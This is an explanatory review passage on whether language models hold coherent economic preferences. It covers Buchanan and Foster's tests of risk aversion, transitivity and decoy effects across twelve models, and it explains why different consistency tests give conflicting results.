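Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, without letting them reason first. The models chose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation. Every model consistently favoured investments with a higher return and lower risk. When they preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, eleven of the models also preferred the first to the third in at least 95% of cases, and Claude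 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%.

All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster score an investment as μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in per cent. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, Qwen would usually choose the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

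The models did much worse on two other tests. When both options were identical, nine of the twelve put more than 95% of the probability on one label, on average. This is harmless when the options are the same, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for it in their other tests. They also added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This should not affect the odds between those two, but it changed how strongly the models preferred one over the other, though not which they preferred. On a scale where 1 means no change, models scored from 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B) down to 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B). A score of 0.12 corresponds to odds changing by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a 60% preference into a 96% one.

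### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because some tests require more exact agreement than others. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, Mazeika and colleagues would find no cycle, but the choices violate Chawla and colleagues' condition. Tests that compare dollar amounts are stricter still, since two answers can favour the same flight by different amounts. With enough repetitions, a statistical test can also reject perfect consistency because of a disagreement too small to matter.

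The results also depend on which options are compared. A parrot and a new legal right for AIs probably differ more in value to a model than two similar jokes do, and a little noise seldom reverses a large difference. High accuracy on a varied list therefore doesn't guarantee consistency between close alternatives.

The age of the models explains less. GPT-3.5 did well on shopping tests in 2023, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed the test of dollar amounts in 2026. Lack of reasoning may explain some of Buchanan and Foster's results, but Chawla and colleagues found violations in reasoning models too, such as DeepSeek-R1.

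Results differ most between tests that repeat one kind of question and tests that compare two kinds. Models are mostly consistent on the first, which include shopping tests, forced choices between events and choices between investments. Ford and colleagues compare two ways of asking about the same offers, and Zhou and Ackerman compare choices with effort. In both, a utility function that fits one kind of answer predicts the other poorly. One would expect this of partly coherent agents, though the dollar amounts concern a described person's preferences and not the model's own.

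A model may not need to be consistent across all contexts. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, because a model told to act as a weather forecaster and then as an investor may have no reason to give matching answers. This is a sensible way to check whether a model does a particular job well, but it leaves out comparisons between roles, where a model with one overall goal would differ from one with a separate goal for each role.
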